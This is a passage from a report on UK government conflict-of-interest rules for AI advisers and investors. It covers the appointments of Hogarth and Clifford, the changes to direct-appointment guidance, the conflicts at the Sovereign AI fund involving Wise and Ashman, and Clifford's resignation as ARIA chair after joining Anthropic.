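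In the survey, 91% of the bodies required a yearly declaration from senior staff and 40% required one from all staff. Most bodies did not know how many staff complied, because 71% kept no central data on compliance. Only five bodies both required a declaration from all staff and could give the auditors compliance figures. Compliance was 100% at one of them and between 81% and 95% at the other four.

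Seventy-one per cent of the bodies had changed their systems in response to Cabinet Office guidance from 2022, and 83% thought they could improve them further. Both figures are self-reported, and neither shows whether the systems work. The auditors independently checked only the bodies' answers about compliance data and sanctions.

The closer study found more serious gaps. Some bodies had not kept the declarations their staff had made. One had a central electronic register, but line managers had not signed off the mitigations in many of the cases the auditors reviewed. None of the six could show that it routinely checked whether declarations were complete, and only one could show that it checked whether people had carried out agreed mitigations.

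Such checks are especially important when the adviser is an investor. A British company's yearly filings list its shareholders, but an American company such as Anthropic does not have to publish a list. A department has to ask for the paperwork to be sure that an adviser has sold their shares in such a company.

The National Audit Office found the strongest controls in procurement, where officials prompted people assessing bids to consider their own conflicts of interest. The Procurement Act 2023 has since added a compulsory conflicts assessment. By contrast, officials leading policy design normally had no duty to check their team's interests. Clifford's terms kept him out of procurement decisions, so nearly all his work was in policy, where controls were weaker.

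The auditors also compared the declaration rules for seven groups, from MPs to junior civil servants. For example, ministers had to declare all their shareholdings, while special advisers had to declare only relevant ones worth over £5,000. The comparison did not include direct ministerial appointees. DSIT presumably had to choose its own figures for them, such as the £2,500 limit on indirect holdings in Clifford's terms.

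The National Audit Office recommended that the Cabinet Office set a clear minimum standard for departments and encourage internal auditors to check that people had carried out their mitigations.

### The published guidance on direct appointments

The Cabinet Office first published the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* on 30 October 2025, replacing the internal desk note. MPs were asking at the time how Peter Mandelson had become ambassador to Washington. The Cabinet Secretary sent the old note to the Foreign Affairs Committee twelve days later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Cabinet Secretary following up on the oral evidence session* (2025).

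The Cabinet Office minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds, told MPs that the October guidance required departments to do more about due diligence, conflicts of interest and transparency. The Cabinet Office updated the text on 16 January 2026 but left the October date at the end, so the changes were probably small. It made more definite changes in the June 2026 version of the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments*.

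| | Desk note, June 2024 | Guidance, October 2025, as updated in January 2026 | Guidance, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the route is justified | Short-term advice, public representation or an independent review | Same, but not merely for speed or to avoid a more open process | Same, and the role should be non-recurring |
| Length | Usually under 18 months, plus up to 18 more | Same | Same |
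| Formal declaration | After the minister confirms the choice | Before the minister confirms it | Same |
| Assessment of interests | By the senior sponsor, or the permanent secretary in high-profile cases | Permanent secretary reports to the Secretary of State; interview first for higher-risk roles | Same |
| Test for going ahead | No actual conflict, and perceived conflicts mitigated | Minister is comfortable that conflicts can be managed | Same |
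| Later updates | Every year, and for new interests | For new interests | Same |
| Security vetting | Not covered | Before the person starts work | Before the appointment is confirmed and announced |
| Publishing the appointment | Announcement and terms of reference | Also time commitment, end date and any pay | Also an entry on a central GOV.UK page |
| Publishing the declaration | Optional | Department decides | Department decides |

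The best change is that candidates now declare their interests while they are still only the minister's preferred choice, so an official who finds a serious problem no longer has to undo a confirmed appointment.

Officials also sort appointments into two tiers by risk. A role is usually in Tier 1, the higher tier, if it concerns a controversial policy, responds to a public controversy or is unusually close to ministers' decisions, or if the candidate is likely to be contentious. A senior civil servant interviews Tier 1 candidates about conflicts of interest and records the outcome. For both tiers, the permanent secretary sends the Secretary of State an assessment of the risks and any mitigations.

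The guidance became weaker in another respect, because it dropped the UK government desk note's ban on appointing anyone with an actual conflict of interest. A senior official now gives advice, and the minister decides whether the conflicts are manageable. Ignoring a written warning would be politically risky for the minister, but the official no longer has a stated power to stop the appointment.

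The practical difference may be small, since officials could already reason that a mitigation removed the actual conflict. The hypothetical adviser with 1% of Alder, the AI testing start-up, might promise to stay out of any decision about it. In 2024 an official had to conclude that this promise left no actual conflict, whereas in 2026 a minister can accept that a conflict exists and still appoint the adviser if the promise looks workable.

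The loss of the yearly update also matters for people who own many start-ups, because young companies often change what they do. An adviser might declare a stake in a recruitment website in 2025, and by 2026 the company might be selling AI software to government. A yearly review would probably prompt the adviser to mention this, but a duty to declare new interests might not, because the adviser has acquired nothing new.

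The guidance now includes a model appointment letter. Under it, appointees should generally declare all financial interests, follow the mitigations they agree with the department and withdraw from matters in which they have a financial interest. They must also cooperate with any investigation of a complaint about them, and the minister can dismiss them at any time without notice. The letter has no standard terms on selling shares, carried interest or new investments, and the guidance does not require anyone to check that a promised sale took place.

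### Who has to publish a declaration

In December 2025 an MP asked Thomas-Symonds whether he would ensure that direct appointees published a declaration of interests on GOV.UK. He referred to the guidance and said departments were responsible for publishing details of their appointments, but made no promise about declarations.

Thomas-Symonds described much stricter requirements on 26 February 2026, in answer to a question about political activity. He said that under the Code of Conduct all potential conflicts should "as a minimum, be declared publicly", usually in the sponsor body's register. The body should update the register twice a year, at the start of the financial year and of the third quarter.

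This is hard to reconcile with the model letter, under which "The Department will determine whether any interests should be published." One possible reading is that a department must publish only the interests it decides are potential conflicts. On that reading, DSIT could have left an adviser's shares in a restaurant off the register, but not a seat at a fund that invests in AI. The Cabinet Office could have clarified this in June 2026, four months after the minister's answer, but it kept the sentence unchanged.

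Information about the appointments themselves has improved. Thomas-Symonds told MPs that a GOV.UK page collecting announcements of direct appointments from across government went live in December 2025. Exemptions from publication also seem to be rare. In another answer, Thomas-Symonds said the Cabinet Office had advised on exempting only one appointment since July 2024, that of a short-term adviser on security and defence policy.

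The new page is less useful for finding out about people appointed before it existed. In March 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office to add everyone still serving, and Thomas-Symonds replied that publication was up to departments. In May an MP asked how many current appointees were missing, and he again pointed to the departments. Since June, departments have had to put all appointments on the page, but entries do not have to include appointees' investments.

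### Jobs after government

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments used to advise former ministers and the most senior officials on whether they could take particular jobs. Critics had long called it toothless because it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) reports that the government closed the committee on 13 October 2025 and split its functions between eight bodies, and argues that the system has not improved since.

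The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* now require former ministers to seek advice from the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards for two years after leaving office. The Civil Service Commission took over the committee's role for senior officials. Its head, Gisela Stuart, sent the Cabinet Office a first quarterly update that month, as the Commission's *Business Appointment Rules* (2025) records. In June 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on changing the rules, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026).

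None of these changes clearly brought direct appointees under the rules. According to the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules* guidance for ministers, the rules apply to ministers and "all other Crown servants, including members of the Civil Service". "Crown servants" could arguably include some direct appointees, even though they are not civil servants, but the Cabinet Office does not treat the rules as a standard part of their terms. The rules appear in neither the minimum contents of an appointment letter nor the model letter. The duty of confidentiality continues after the appointment ends, but it does not restrict whom the person may work for.

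The rules therefore probably do not cover an adviser automatically, whether or not the post is paid. A department can still write them into an adviser's terms. Munby implied in the 2023 letter that DSIT would do this for Hogarth's taskforce.

### The Ethics and Integrity Commission's recommendations

The Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced the Committee on Standards in Public Life in October 2025. It is an independent body that promotes standards but does not punish breaches. On 11 March 2026 Starmer asked it to review lobbying, financial disclosure and access to government (UK government, *Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government*, 2026). The commission reported on 9 July.

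Most of its recommendations concerned lobbying. The existing public register covers only consultant lobbyists, who work for paying clients and account for an estimated 4% of lobbying, according to the Ethics and Integrity Commission's *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On*. Companies and trade groups that lobby for themselves do not have to register. The Commission wanted a register of all lobbying and a tenfold rise to £75,000 in the fine for breaking the rules (Morning Star's *Government watchdog calls for lobbying crackdown* (2026)).

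The proposed register would require lobbyists to record communications with ministers, special advisers, senior officials and any other government adviser, "paid or unpaid", of equivalent rank to a director, according to Allott (2026), in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*. Officials would also refuse meetings about lobbying matters with organisations that had not registered.

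If this had been law in 2024, the public might have learned which AI companies and industry groups approached Clifford while he was writing his plan. That would have addressed part of Beeban Kidron's complaint about private discussions. But direct appointees have no civil service grade, so somebody would have to decide whether a part-time adviser was equivalent to a director. A lobbying register records what outsiders ask for, so it would not have shown what Clifford himself owned. He also already knew what start-up investors wanted without having to meet them.

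The Commission criticised the lack of meaningful sanctions for breaching the Business Appointment Rules, which cover jobs taken after leaving government. Legal experts had concluded that the government could enforce the rules in law only if it was willing to use criminal penalties, and the Commission worried that a punitive system would discourage talented people from joining the public sector. It recommended that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions, including against companies that hire former officials, and publish a central list of serious breaches. Allott reported no proposal to extend the rules to direct appointees, so tougher rules might still not apply to an AI adviser.

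The Commission was less worried about financial disclosure. It told MPs that the existing arrangements were broadly sound but could be better, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Ethics and Integrity Commission on the EIC's Report* (2026). It wanted the Cabinet Office to make officials' declared interests easier for the public to find and understand, and to replace departments' separate forms with better technology. A single searchable register would have helped anyone piecing together Clifford's interests from DSIT, ARIA and company filings, but it would not have filled the gaps in what DSIT chose to publish.

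Starmer was about to leave office when the report appeared, and the Institute for Government noted that the incoming prime minister would have to decide how to respond. Andy Burnham's government does not appear to have responded by early December 2026. In October the Ethics and Integrity Commission's *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* acknowledged progress in several areas but urged faster reform. Nine days later Doug Chalmers, who chairs the commission, wrote in its *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that "momentum has slowed" and that the lobbying plan was with the Prime Minister.

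### Hogarth's and Clifford's appointments under the June 2026 guidance

Taking Hogarth's appointment of June 2023 and Clifford's of January 2025 through the June 2026 guidance shows how much the rewriting would have changed.

Under the UK government guidance, officials would first have had to advise ministers on whether a direct appointment was the right route. In Hogarth's case, they would have had to warn about duties that looked "executive or quasi-executive" and explain how authority would run through a senior civil servant. Ministers had promised his taskforce delegated authority. Its director did not arrive until September 2023, so DSIT would probably have had to name a responsible official sooner.

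The word "non-recurring" would have been harder to apply by February 2025, when DSIT reappointed Hogarth. The chair of a new taskforce is arguably a non-recurring role, but the taskforce had since become a permanent institute that would presumably always need a chair. Officials would have had good reason to suggest an open competition. The time limit would not have required one, because Hogarth served just under 30 months in total and the maximum is normally 36.

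Clifford's 2024 review of AI policy was clearly a one-off task. His post as adviser was less clearly so, since the government gave Jade Leung a similar post about two weeks after he left. The time limit would not have affected Clifford either, because it applies to each appointment separately and departments do not have to add up one person's successive posts.

Both appointments would surely have been Tier 1, with an interview and a written assessment before the minister's final decision. That might have changed little for Hogarth, because the government had already agreed mitigations with him by the time it announced his name. The assessment would have had to describe the mitigations, but he would not have had to complete them, so Munby could still have been working through Hogarth's holdings four months later. DSIT already knew a good deal about Clifford's interests from his review post,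 so an earlier declaration would have added little.

The new test for going ahead with an appointment would have made Clifford's easier to justify. He still owned shares in Faculty and dozens of other technology companies when he became adviser, and the desk note then in force did not allow any actual conflict. Officials must have decided that his fifteen conditions resolved the conflict. In 2026 they would only have had to advise that it was manageable, which is a more realistic test for a working investor.

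Hogarth and Clifford both accepted mitigations that were more detailed than anything in the model letter. The letter has no equivalent of Hogarth's fixed sale price or Clifford's ban on new AI investments. It does repeat the duty to withdraw, but Clifford would have had the same trouble applying that duty to advice about the whole AI sector.

Since June 2026, ministers have had to wait for security clearance before naming anyone who needs it. Had that rule applied in 2023, it could have delayed Hogarth's announcement, because his taskforce worked on national security risks and he probably needed clearance. Ministers wanted the taskforce working before the November summit, and even a two-month delay would have used up nearly half the time available.

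The government announced Hogarth's and Clifford's appointments anyway. Under the June guidance, it would also have had to list them on the central page, with the expected time commitment and end date. But DSIT would still have decided whether to publish the two advisers' interests. It could have waited sixteen months to publish Hogarth's, as it did, and left Clifford's seat at Hakluyt Capital and his firm's 449 companies off the register.

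Following the minister's answer of February 2026 would have made a much bigger difference. Hogarth started in June 2023, so DSIT would have had to add his potential conflicts to its register in the October refresh, at the start of the third quarter. Munby told the Lords committee that same month that she would not publish the agreed measures. In his answer, however, Thomas-Symonds was relying on a 2019 Code that already applied to Hogarth. If he read the Code correctly, DSIT did not need new rules to publish a year earlier.

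Neither man would have faced any new restriction on leaving, and Clifford's ten-week limit already went further than the 2026 model letter. Unless a department adds its own terms, an AI adviser can still join an AI company immediately after leaving Downing Street, provided they keep the government's information confidential.

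## 2026: Venture investors at the head of the Sovereign AI fund

On 16 April 2026 the government launched Sovereign AI, a fund that invests public money in young British AI companies. It grew out of the last recommendation in Clifford's Action Plan. Its chair, James Wise, has remained a partner at the London venture firm Balderton Capital. In May the fund appointed Suzanne Ashman, who had been a venture investor for a decade, to run it as managing partner.

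Wise and Ashman lead a body that selects individual companies and funds them, often alongside private firms like their own, whereas Hogarth and Clifford worked on policies that affected many companies.

### What the fund can give a company

The government backed the fund with up to £500 million, according to its *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The Chancellor added £140 million in the autumn Budget. The fund buys shares on commercial terms. Boardwave (2026), a network for software company leaders, told its members that these investments were capped at £20 million. They usually range from £1 million to £10 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*.

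A start-up can also get up to a million free hours on the specialist chips in the state's supercomputers. If an hour would otherwise cost £2, the full allocation is worth £2 million. The fund also offers grants and contracts of up to £10 million, visa decisions within a working day, and help with regulation and finding government customers.

Six start-ups received computing time at the launch. The fund agreed a right of first refusal with several of them, which lets it take up a future investment before others can. TechRound's *UK government launch Sovereign AI Unit* reported that, before April, the unit had already put £8 million into a data set for drug discovery and given computing time to a materials project at Cambridge.

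### Why choosing companies is different from giving advice

A fund's chair can affect the value of a particular holding much more directly than a policy adviser can. Suppose the chair's firm already owns part of a fictional start-up, Elm, which is seeking £8 million from the state. If the two sides value Elm at £40 million before the investment, the taxpayer gets 16.7% of the company. At £32 million, the taxpayer gets 20%. The fund should therefore negotiate for the lower valuation, even though the higher one would benefit the chair's firm.

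The chair can have a conflict even if the firm owns no part of Elm. The firm may own a rival that would suffer if Elm got free computing time, or it may want to invest in Elm but find that the state gets to invest first. It could also gain from information, because founders looking for money reveal their plans, customers and technical results. Even if the fund turned Elm down, the chair would still know whether Elm was a good investment.

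Boardwave compares the taxpayer to a limited partner, an investor who supplies a private fund's money but does not choose its investments. Limited partners usually protect themselves by contract, for example by restricting the managers' work for other funds or having a committee of investors approve any deal in which a manager has an interest. The taxpayer has to rely on whatever the department agreed with Wise and Ashman.

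### How Wise was appointed and what he declared

In the written answer that recorded the end of Hogarth's term, Murray listed Wise as "Sovereign AI Champion" for ten days a year, from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026. This was almost certainly a direct ministerial appointment, since DSIT describes that route as suitable for people who "champion" a subject. The government does not appear to have announced a competition for the post. By January 2026 it was calling him the unit's chair. ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding* reported at the launch that he would remain a partner at Balderton. It is unclear whether ministers have renewed his term.

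The Cabinet Office first published its guidance on direct appointments three weeks before Wise's term began. Under that guidance, Wise should have declared his interests and the permanent secretary should have assessed them before the minister confirmed him.

Neither Wise's declaration nor any mitigation appears to be public. DSIT's page for individual appointees' registers shows no addition after Hogarth's in October 2024. Hogarth had to stay out of Plural's investments in companies within his institute's scope. The department may well have set Wise strict conditions in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether he has to stay out of Balderton's AI investments or whether he has given up any shares or carried interest.

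### Who takes the investment decisions

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described the fund's structure in a written answer of 22 May, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk. An investment committee, chaired by the managing partner, chooses the companies and can approve investments up to a set limit. The committee gets its authority from the board of British Technology Investments, a government-owned company, and reports every month to that board and to a separate Strategy Board.

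Exceptional cases may go to the company's board, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. That answer calls the committee "independent", presumably meaning independent of ministers, since the fund's managing partner chairs it.

Narayan did not mention Wise in his description. Wise's profile on Balderton's website, which TechRound quoted, describes his government role as support on strategy, so he most probably chairs the Strategy Board. If so, he may have no formal vote on individual companies.

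But at the launch, he spoke as if he took part in the decisions. "We are venture investors," he said, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*. By then the fund had made its first investment, in Callosum, whose software lets different types of chip work together. Ashman had not yet been appointed, and it is unclear who chaired the committee then.

### One investment decision, step by step

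Wise told the launch audience that the fund had heard a company was raising money and, the following week, met the founders on Monday, did its due diligence on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and took them out to celebrate on Thursday. If that company were Elm, Balderton's interests could matter at every stage.

**The week before**

The fund needs to know whether Balderton owns shares in Elm or a rival, or is thinking of investing in Elm. Wise can say at once whether it owns shares in Elm. Identifying rivals takes judgement, because start-ups often change their products and may compete with companies that describe themselves quite differently. He may not know whether a colleague is talking to Elm about investing. Asking around at Balderton would reveal the state's interest in Elm, so an official may have to make the check.

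On Monday, Wise should miss the meeting with the founders if the answer to any of the three questions is yes. Leaving the room before the final decision would be too late, because he would already know Elm's plans.

On Tuesday, the fund's staff examine Elm's technology and accounts, and may call its customers. If Balderton has invested in one of those customers, the customer's opinion is still useful, but somebody should record the connection. The connection alone would not normally require Wise to withdraw.

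On Wednesday, the committee decides whether to invest and at what price. If Balderton is an existing shareholder, it wants a high price and the taxpayer wants a low one. If it is buying new shares in the same round, both want a low price, but Balderton has a reason to want the state to invest, because a better-funded company is a safer investment. Wise should stay out of the decision in either case. His absence may not fully solve the problem if he chairs the board that oversees the committee, since its members will know which firm he works for.

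The conflict of interest lasts as long as the state owns its shares, because the fund may have to decide whether to invest again, how to vote or when to sell. Wise also promised that the fund would introduce founders to "the best investors in the world" when they needed larger sums. Balderton backs companies from their first rounds to a stock market listing, according to London Tech Week's *James Wise*, so it could reasonably expect some of those introductions. A sensible condition would bar Wise from introducing founders to his own firm.

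With only four days to decide, the fund would have little time to argue about this, so it would need an up-to-date list of Balderton's companies and an official who could rule on doubtful cases the same day. It may have both, but it has not described them publicly.

### The overlap with Balderton's investments

The fund is not known to have invested in any of Wise's companies. Its investments include Callosum, Isomorphic Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, according to Sifted's *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*. In November 2026 the government announced investments in three more companies. Potential Sciences uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026)), Fractile designs chips, and Agon is a defence company. The fund has also backed CuspAI and Olix.

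Wise's investments at Balderton include Depop, GoCardless, Convergence, Prior Labs, Writer, Tibber and Quantum Systems. None is among the fund's known investments or the six companies that received computing time at the launch. The government did not name Balderton among the other investors in Fractile (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)) or Agon (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026)).

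This is reassuring but incomplete. Wise's public profiles list only some of his deals, his partners have made many others, and the government named only some of the co-investors. Companies can also be connected without sharing an owner. Quantum Systems makes drones and Agon is building a virtual battlefield for testing military AI, so Quantum Systems could become Agon's customer or competitor. Nobody has reported any dealings between them.

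The risk of favouritism also depends on the size of the state's stake, and is greatest in small early rounds, where a few million pounds may decide whether a company survives. Fractile raised over £500 million at a valuation of more than £5 billion, so an investment at the £20 million cap would buy less than 0.4% of the company and hardly affect its prospects. Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, noted that the government did not disclose its share of the $70 million Agon raised.

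### Suzanne Ashman's appointment

Ashman had been a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, two venture firms in the Phoenix Court group. The group's executive chairman is Saul Klein, a former DSIT board member. Ashman is married to Euan Blair, the eldest son of the former prime minister Tony Blair.

Unlike Wise, Ashman is a civil servant and was appointed through a competition. It lasted three months, had five stages and involved more than 60 candidates, according to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). The fund's staff, other civil servants and outside experts interviewed her. As a crown servant, she will also be subject to the Business Appointment Rules when she leaves.

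The fund's statement names none of Ashman's interests, despite its title. Its one general condition is that she stays out of decisions that may overlap with her personal or financial interests. It adds that she agreed the mitigations with the permanent secretary.

On 13 May an MP asked how the government had made sure that personal or political connections, including any to "former senior political figures", did not influence the choice. Narayan replied that ministers had taken no part in the recruitment and had no authority over the result. He did not mention the Blair family. A second question was about her venture capital roles and personal connections (Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026)). When an MP asked a third time how she had been appointed, he gave almost the same answer on 5 June (Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026)).

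These answers deal fairly well with the suspicion that a minister picked her, and there is no evidence that her family helped her. But the MPs who asked still did not know what she owned.

### The declaration sent by mistake

On 4 December, the Nerve's *Revealed: Tony Blair's daughter-in-law* (2026) partly answered the question of whether Ashman had investments in AI companies. The news site had asked BIST this in a Freedom of Information request in October. BIST refused because answering would cost too much, but accidentally attached her private declaration to the email. It later asked the Nerve to delete the documents.

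Ashman's declaration is dated 10 November 2026, about six months after her appointment. It is probably an update, since Narayan said in May that she and the permanent secretary had already discussed her mitigations in detail. Ashman declares carried interest in 17 funds that her former employers set up. She also says she keeps up professional relationships with former colleagues and founders of the companies they backed.

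The Nerve used company filings to link three of her 17 carried interests to CuspAI and Olix, both backed by the state fund. She also has a direct personal investment in a third company that the state fund backs. She therefore stands to profit if any of the three does well, although her gains from CuspAI and Olix also depend on how the other investments perform in the funds where she holds carried interest.

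Phoenix Court's funds first invested in CuspAI and Olix in 2024, and invested again in the companies' latest rounds, in July and August 2026. The Sovereign AI fund's announcement that Ashman had joined is dated August (Sovereign AI (2026)), so it is unclear whether she had started work by then. There is no evidence that she took part in the state's decision to back any of the three companies, and the condition published in May should have prevented her from doing so.

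Recusal does not remove her financial interest, however, and because she chairs the investment committee, somebody else has to lead every later decision about the three companies. The department could ask her to give up any personal gain from them, as Hogarth did with Stability AI. That would be more complicated for carried interest, but an accountant could work out how much of a payout came from one company.

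The Nerve also reported that LocalGlobe had invested in Multiverse, Euan Blair's training company, while Ashman worked there. Multiverse has won more than £21 million in government contracts. The company is not among the state fund's known recipients, so this is a family interest to declare but not a sign of conflict over the fund's investments so far.

### What the public can learn about all four

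| | Hogarth | Clifford | Wise | Ashman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of post | Direct ministerial appointment | Direct ministerial appointment | Almost certainly a direct ministerial appointment | Civil service |
| Holdings the government published | Five AI companies, without values | Fifty holdings, without values | None found | None |
| Conditions it published | Sales, a fixed price and recusals | Fifteen conditions as adviser | None found | One general promise of recusal |
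| Time from starting or appointment to first register | Sixteen months | Less than three months | None found after a year | None after six months |
| Main other source | Company announcements | A Freedom of Information release | Public profiles of his investments | A declaration sent by mistake |

The government has published the least about Wise and Ashman, the two people closest to decisions on individual companies. Balderton's better-known investments are easy to find, but Wise's share of the profits from them and his private holdings are not. In 2024 DSIT answered a request about Clifford by publishing his register of interests. In 2026 its successor refused a request about Ashman, although it held a document that would have answered much of it.

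Commercial secrecy may be a reason not to publish every company in 17 private funds. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a short list of companies that have received public money and in which a senior member of the Sovereign AI fund has an interest, because the state announces most of those public investments anyway.

### The defence of investors, and the criticism

The government wanted the fund to work like a private venture firm, and the obvious way to achieve that was to hire people from such firms. The law firm Travers Smith argued in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* that a fund's success depends on its team's judgement and experience, and that the government seemed to have got this right with Wise. Some venture investors had predicted that the fund would be slow and bureaucratic. Wise answered them by making a decision in four days, and an official who had never priced a start-up would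 have struggled to decide as quickly.

An experienced investor may also be better at turning down bad companies, which matters when most start-ups fail. But this defence applies more strongly to Ashman, who left her firm to run the fund, than to Wise, who is due to work ten days a year. The state could probably have bought much of his advice without making a serving partner the fund's chair.

The New Contract, a group that campaigns on how AI affects the economy, found through Freedom of Information requests that more than a third of "Sovereign AI" funding had gone to companies ultimately owned in the United States. Its director, Tom Darling, reported this in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He wants public money to come with conditions, including continued British ownership and a guarantee that the resulting data and intellectual property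 stay in Britain.

Darling did not list the companies in his article, and companies can have an American parent for different reasons. Some British founders, for example, set up a US holding company to attract investors but keep most of their staff in Britain. The finding raises a fair question about what makes the investments "sovereign", but it is not evidence that anyone at the fund favoured a company they had a stake in.

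The fund's two aims can conflict when a foreign company wants to buy a start-up it has backed. Wise has said that a company must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success", and for a venture investor success often means selling to a larger company. The American firm Salesforce bought Convergence, one of his own investments, and Etsy, also American, bought Depop. If a US company made a high offer for a start-up that both the state and Balderton had backed, Balderton would have good reason to accept, but ministers might want to keep the company British. Wise would have to withdraw from the discussion when his experience of selling companies would be most useful to the fund.

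## Late 2026: Clifford's move to Anthropic and his resignation from ARIA

Matt Clifford remained chair of ARIA when he left Downing Street at the end of July 2025, as Research Live's *Government's AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* reported. On 2 September 2026, news came out that he was joining Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, but within four days he gave up his plan to stay at ARIA.

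The fullest official account is a letter that the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), sent to MPs on 18 September. Officials at BIST, ARIA's new sponsor department, learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take the job. They assessed whether he could still chair the agency, and in August the interim permanent secretary agreed mitigations. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department started looking for a successor.

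Tom Darling wrote in openDemocracy that Clifford would stay for six months, but Jones (2026) reports in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Clifford also gave the date as 6 November.

The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out that nobody had alleged that Clifford did anything improper. There is also no evidence that he did. The argument was over whether BIST should have let one person hold both posts, and whether a former adviser to the Prime Minister should have been free to join an AI company so soon.

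### Why the two posts conflicted

Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, a full-time job according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. As part of a 70-person policy team, he was to lead the company's work with governments outside North America, apparently including the British government, which had appointed him to ARIA. Anthropic told The Stack that the aim was to maintain "productive relationships with governments in every region". Two Commons committee chairs called the job a "global lobbying role".

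ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, and others with rival AI providers, according to a Sifted report cited by The Next Web. Neither outlet gave the value of the Anthropic licence. If it covered ordinary office use, it was probably a small purchase for an agency with about £800 million to hand out.

ARIA's research funding was the more serious problem. The agency pays for work in fields from neurotechnology to climate science, and much of it involves AI. Suppose ARIA funds a fictional start-up, Rowan, to develop a chip that runs AI models on half the usual electricity. Investors value Rowan at £30 million because they do not know whether the chip works. A progress report to ARIA's board shows that it does, which would raise the value to £90 million if the news got out. An AI company that heard first could buy Rowan for £60 million less than it was worth. ARIA's chair could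 alert the company just by remarking that Rowan was worth a look, without passing on the report.

Darling raised a risk of this kind in openDemocracy, pointing out that ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. He noted that Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, including the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. He did not suggest that ARIA had funded any of the four.

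Clifford's public office could also help Anthropic even if he passed on no information. A foreign minister who met him to discuss Anthropic's plans would also be meeting the chair of a British state agency, and might reasonably wonder whether the British government approved of his proposals.

In 2023 DSIT had made Ian Hogarth sell his Anthropic shares because he was to chair the taskforce that would examine the company's models. ARIA does not test Anthropic's models, so BIST had some reason to be less strict. But a full-time job is at least as strong a tie as a shareholding, and Clifford could remove the interest completely only by giving up one of the posts.

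### The arrangement BIST agreed in August

The government announced the reorganisation that created BIST in the week of 22 July, according to a letter from the MP Liam Byrne that Beyond the Vote (2026) summarised. BIST officials heard about Clifford's plans less than two weeks later.

They assessed the conflict under the Code of Conduct. McDonald said that, as a result, Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that "could be considered to benefit Anthropic", and there would be safeguards to stop anything he learned at ARIA from being used to the company's advantage. McDonald summarised these terms but did not publish them.

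Anthropic and ARIA described the recusal differently. Anthropic told the press that Clifford would stay out of "any Anthropic-related business at Aria". An ARIA spokesperson said he would step back from any business where a conflict could arise, and that the department had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed robust mitigations.

The two descriptions lead to different results in a case like Rowan's. Clifford could have stayed in the room under Anthropic's description, because a grant to a chip start-up is not Anthropic-related business. Under McDonald's description, he should probably have left, because Anthropic would benefit from cheaper computing. Clifford may have agreed to the stricter version from the start, but outsiders cannot check this without the text.

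Anthropic also said that Clifford had taken no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them, and that ARIA's executive team had handled them with outside lawyers behind an "ethical wall". Ethical walls, which are standard in law firms and banks, are rules and access controls that keep information about a deal away from colleagues with a conflict of interest. Nobody has contradicted Anthropic's account. But as described, the wall covered only dealings between the two organisations, including the licence, and not what Clifford learned about other companies through ARIA's research programmes as its chair.

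McDonald did not say when Clifford began talking to Anthropic about the job. Such talks usually start before a candidate has a firm intention to report, and during them the candidate has a reason to please the prospective employer. In the United States, Section 208 of Title 18 treats the interests of an organisation that an official is negotiating with for a job as the official's own. If Clifford's talks began before 31 July, the ethical wall may have been the only protection until then, and it is not clear when ARIA put it in place.

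Clifford wrote in his resignation post that he had completed his "first full term" in August. The government must therefore have renewed or extended his appointment at about the time officials were assessing the conflict, unless it had done so earlier. Ministers could easily have avoided the conflict by letting his term end after four years' work.

### The stricter terms for his last two months

After Clifford resigned, the interim permanent secretary agreed further mitigations for the period to 6 November. McDonald set these out in much more detail.

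| Subject | August, as McDonald summarised it | Transition, to 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic | Discussions and decisions that could influence the wider AI sector and give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, directly or indirectly |
| Information | Clifford's knowledge from ARIA must not help Anthropic | Same, and he keeps sensitive government information confidential; ARIA must not share sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector inappropriately |
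| Deals with Anthropic | Not mentioned separately | ARIA agrees no partnerships with Anthropic, and Clifford sees no papers about possible ones |
| Use of the ARIA chair | Not mentioned | Clifford must not use it, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile |
| Anthropic's public positions | Not mentioned | Clifford considers whether they could seem to conflict with his duties at ARIA, and reports any concern |
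| Checks | Officials keep the terms under review | Also, ARIA reports to BIST every fortnight, and its chief executive briefs the board |

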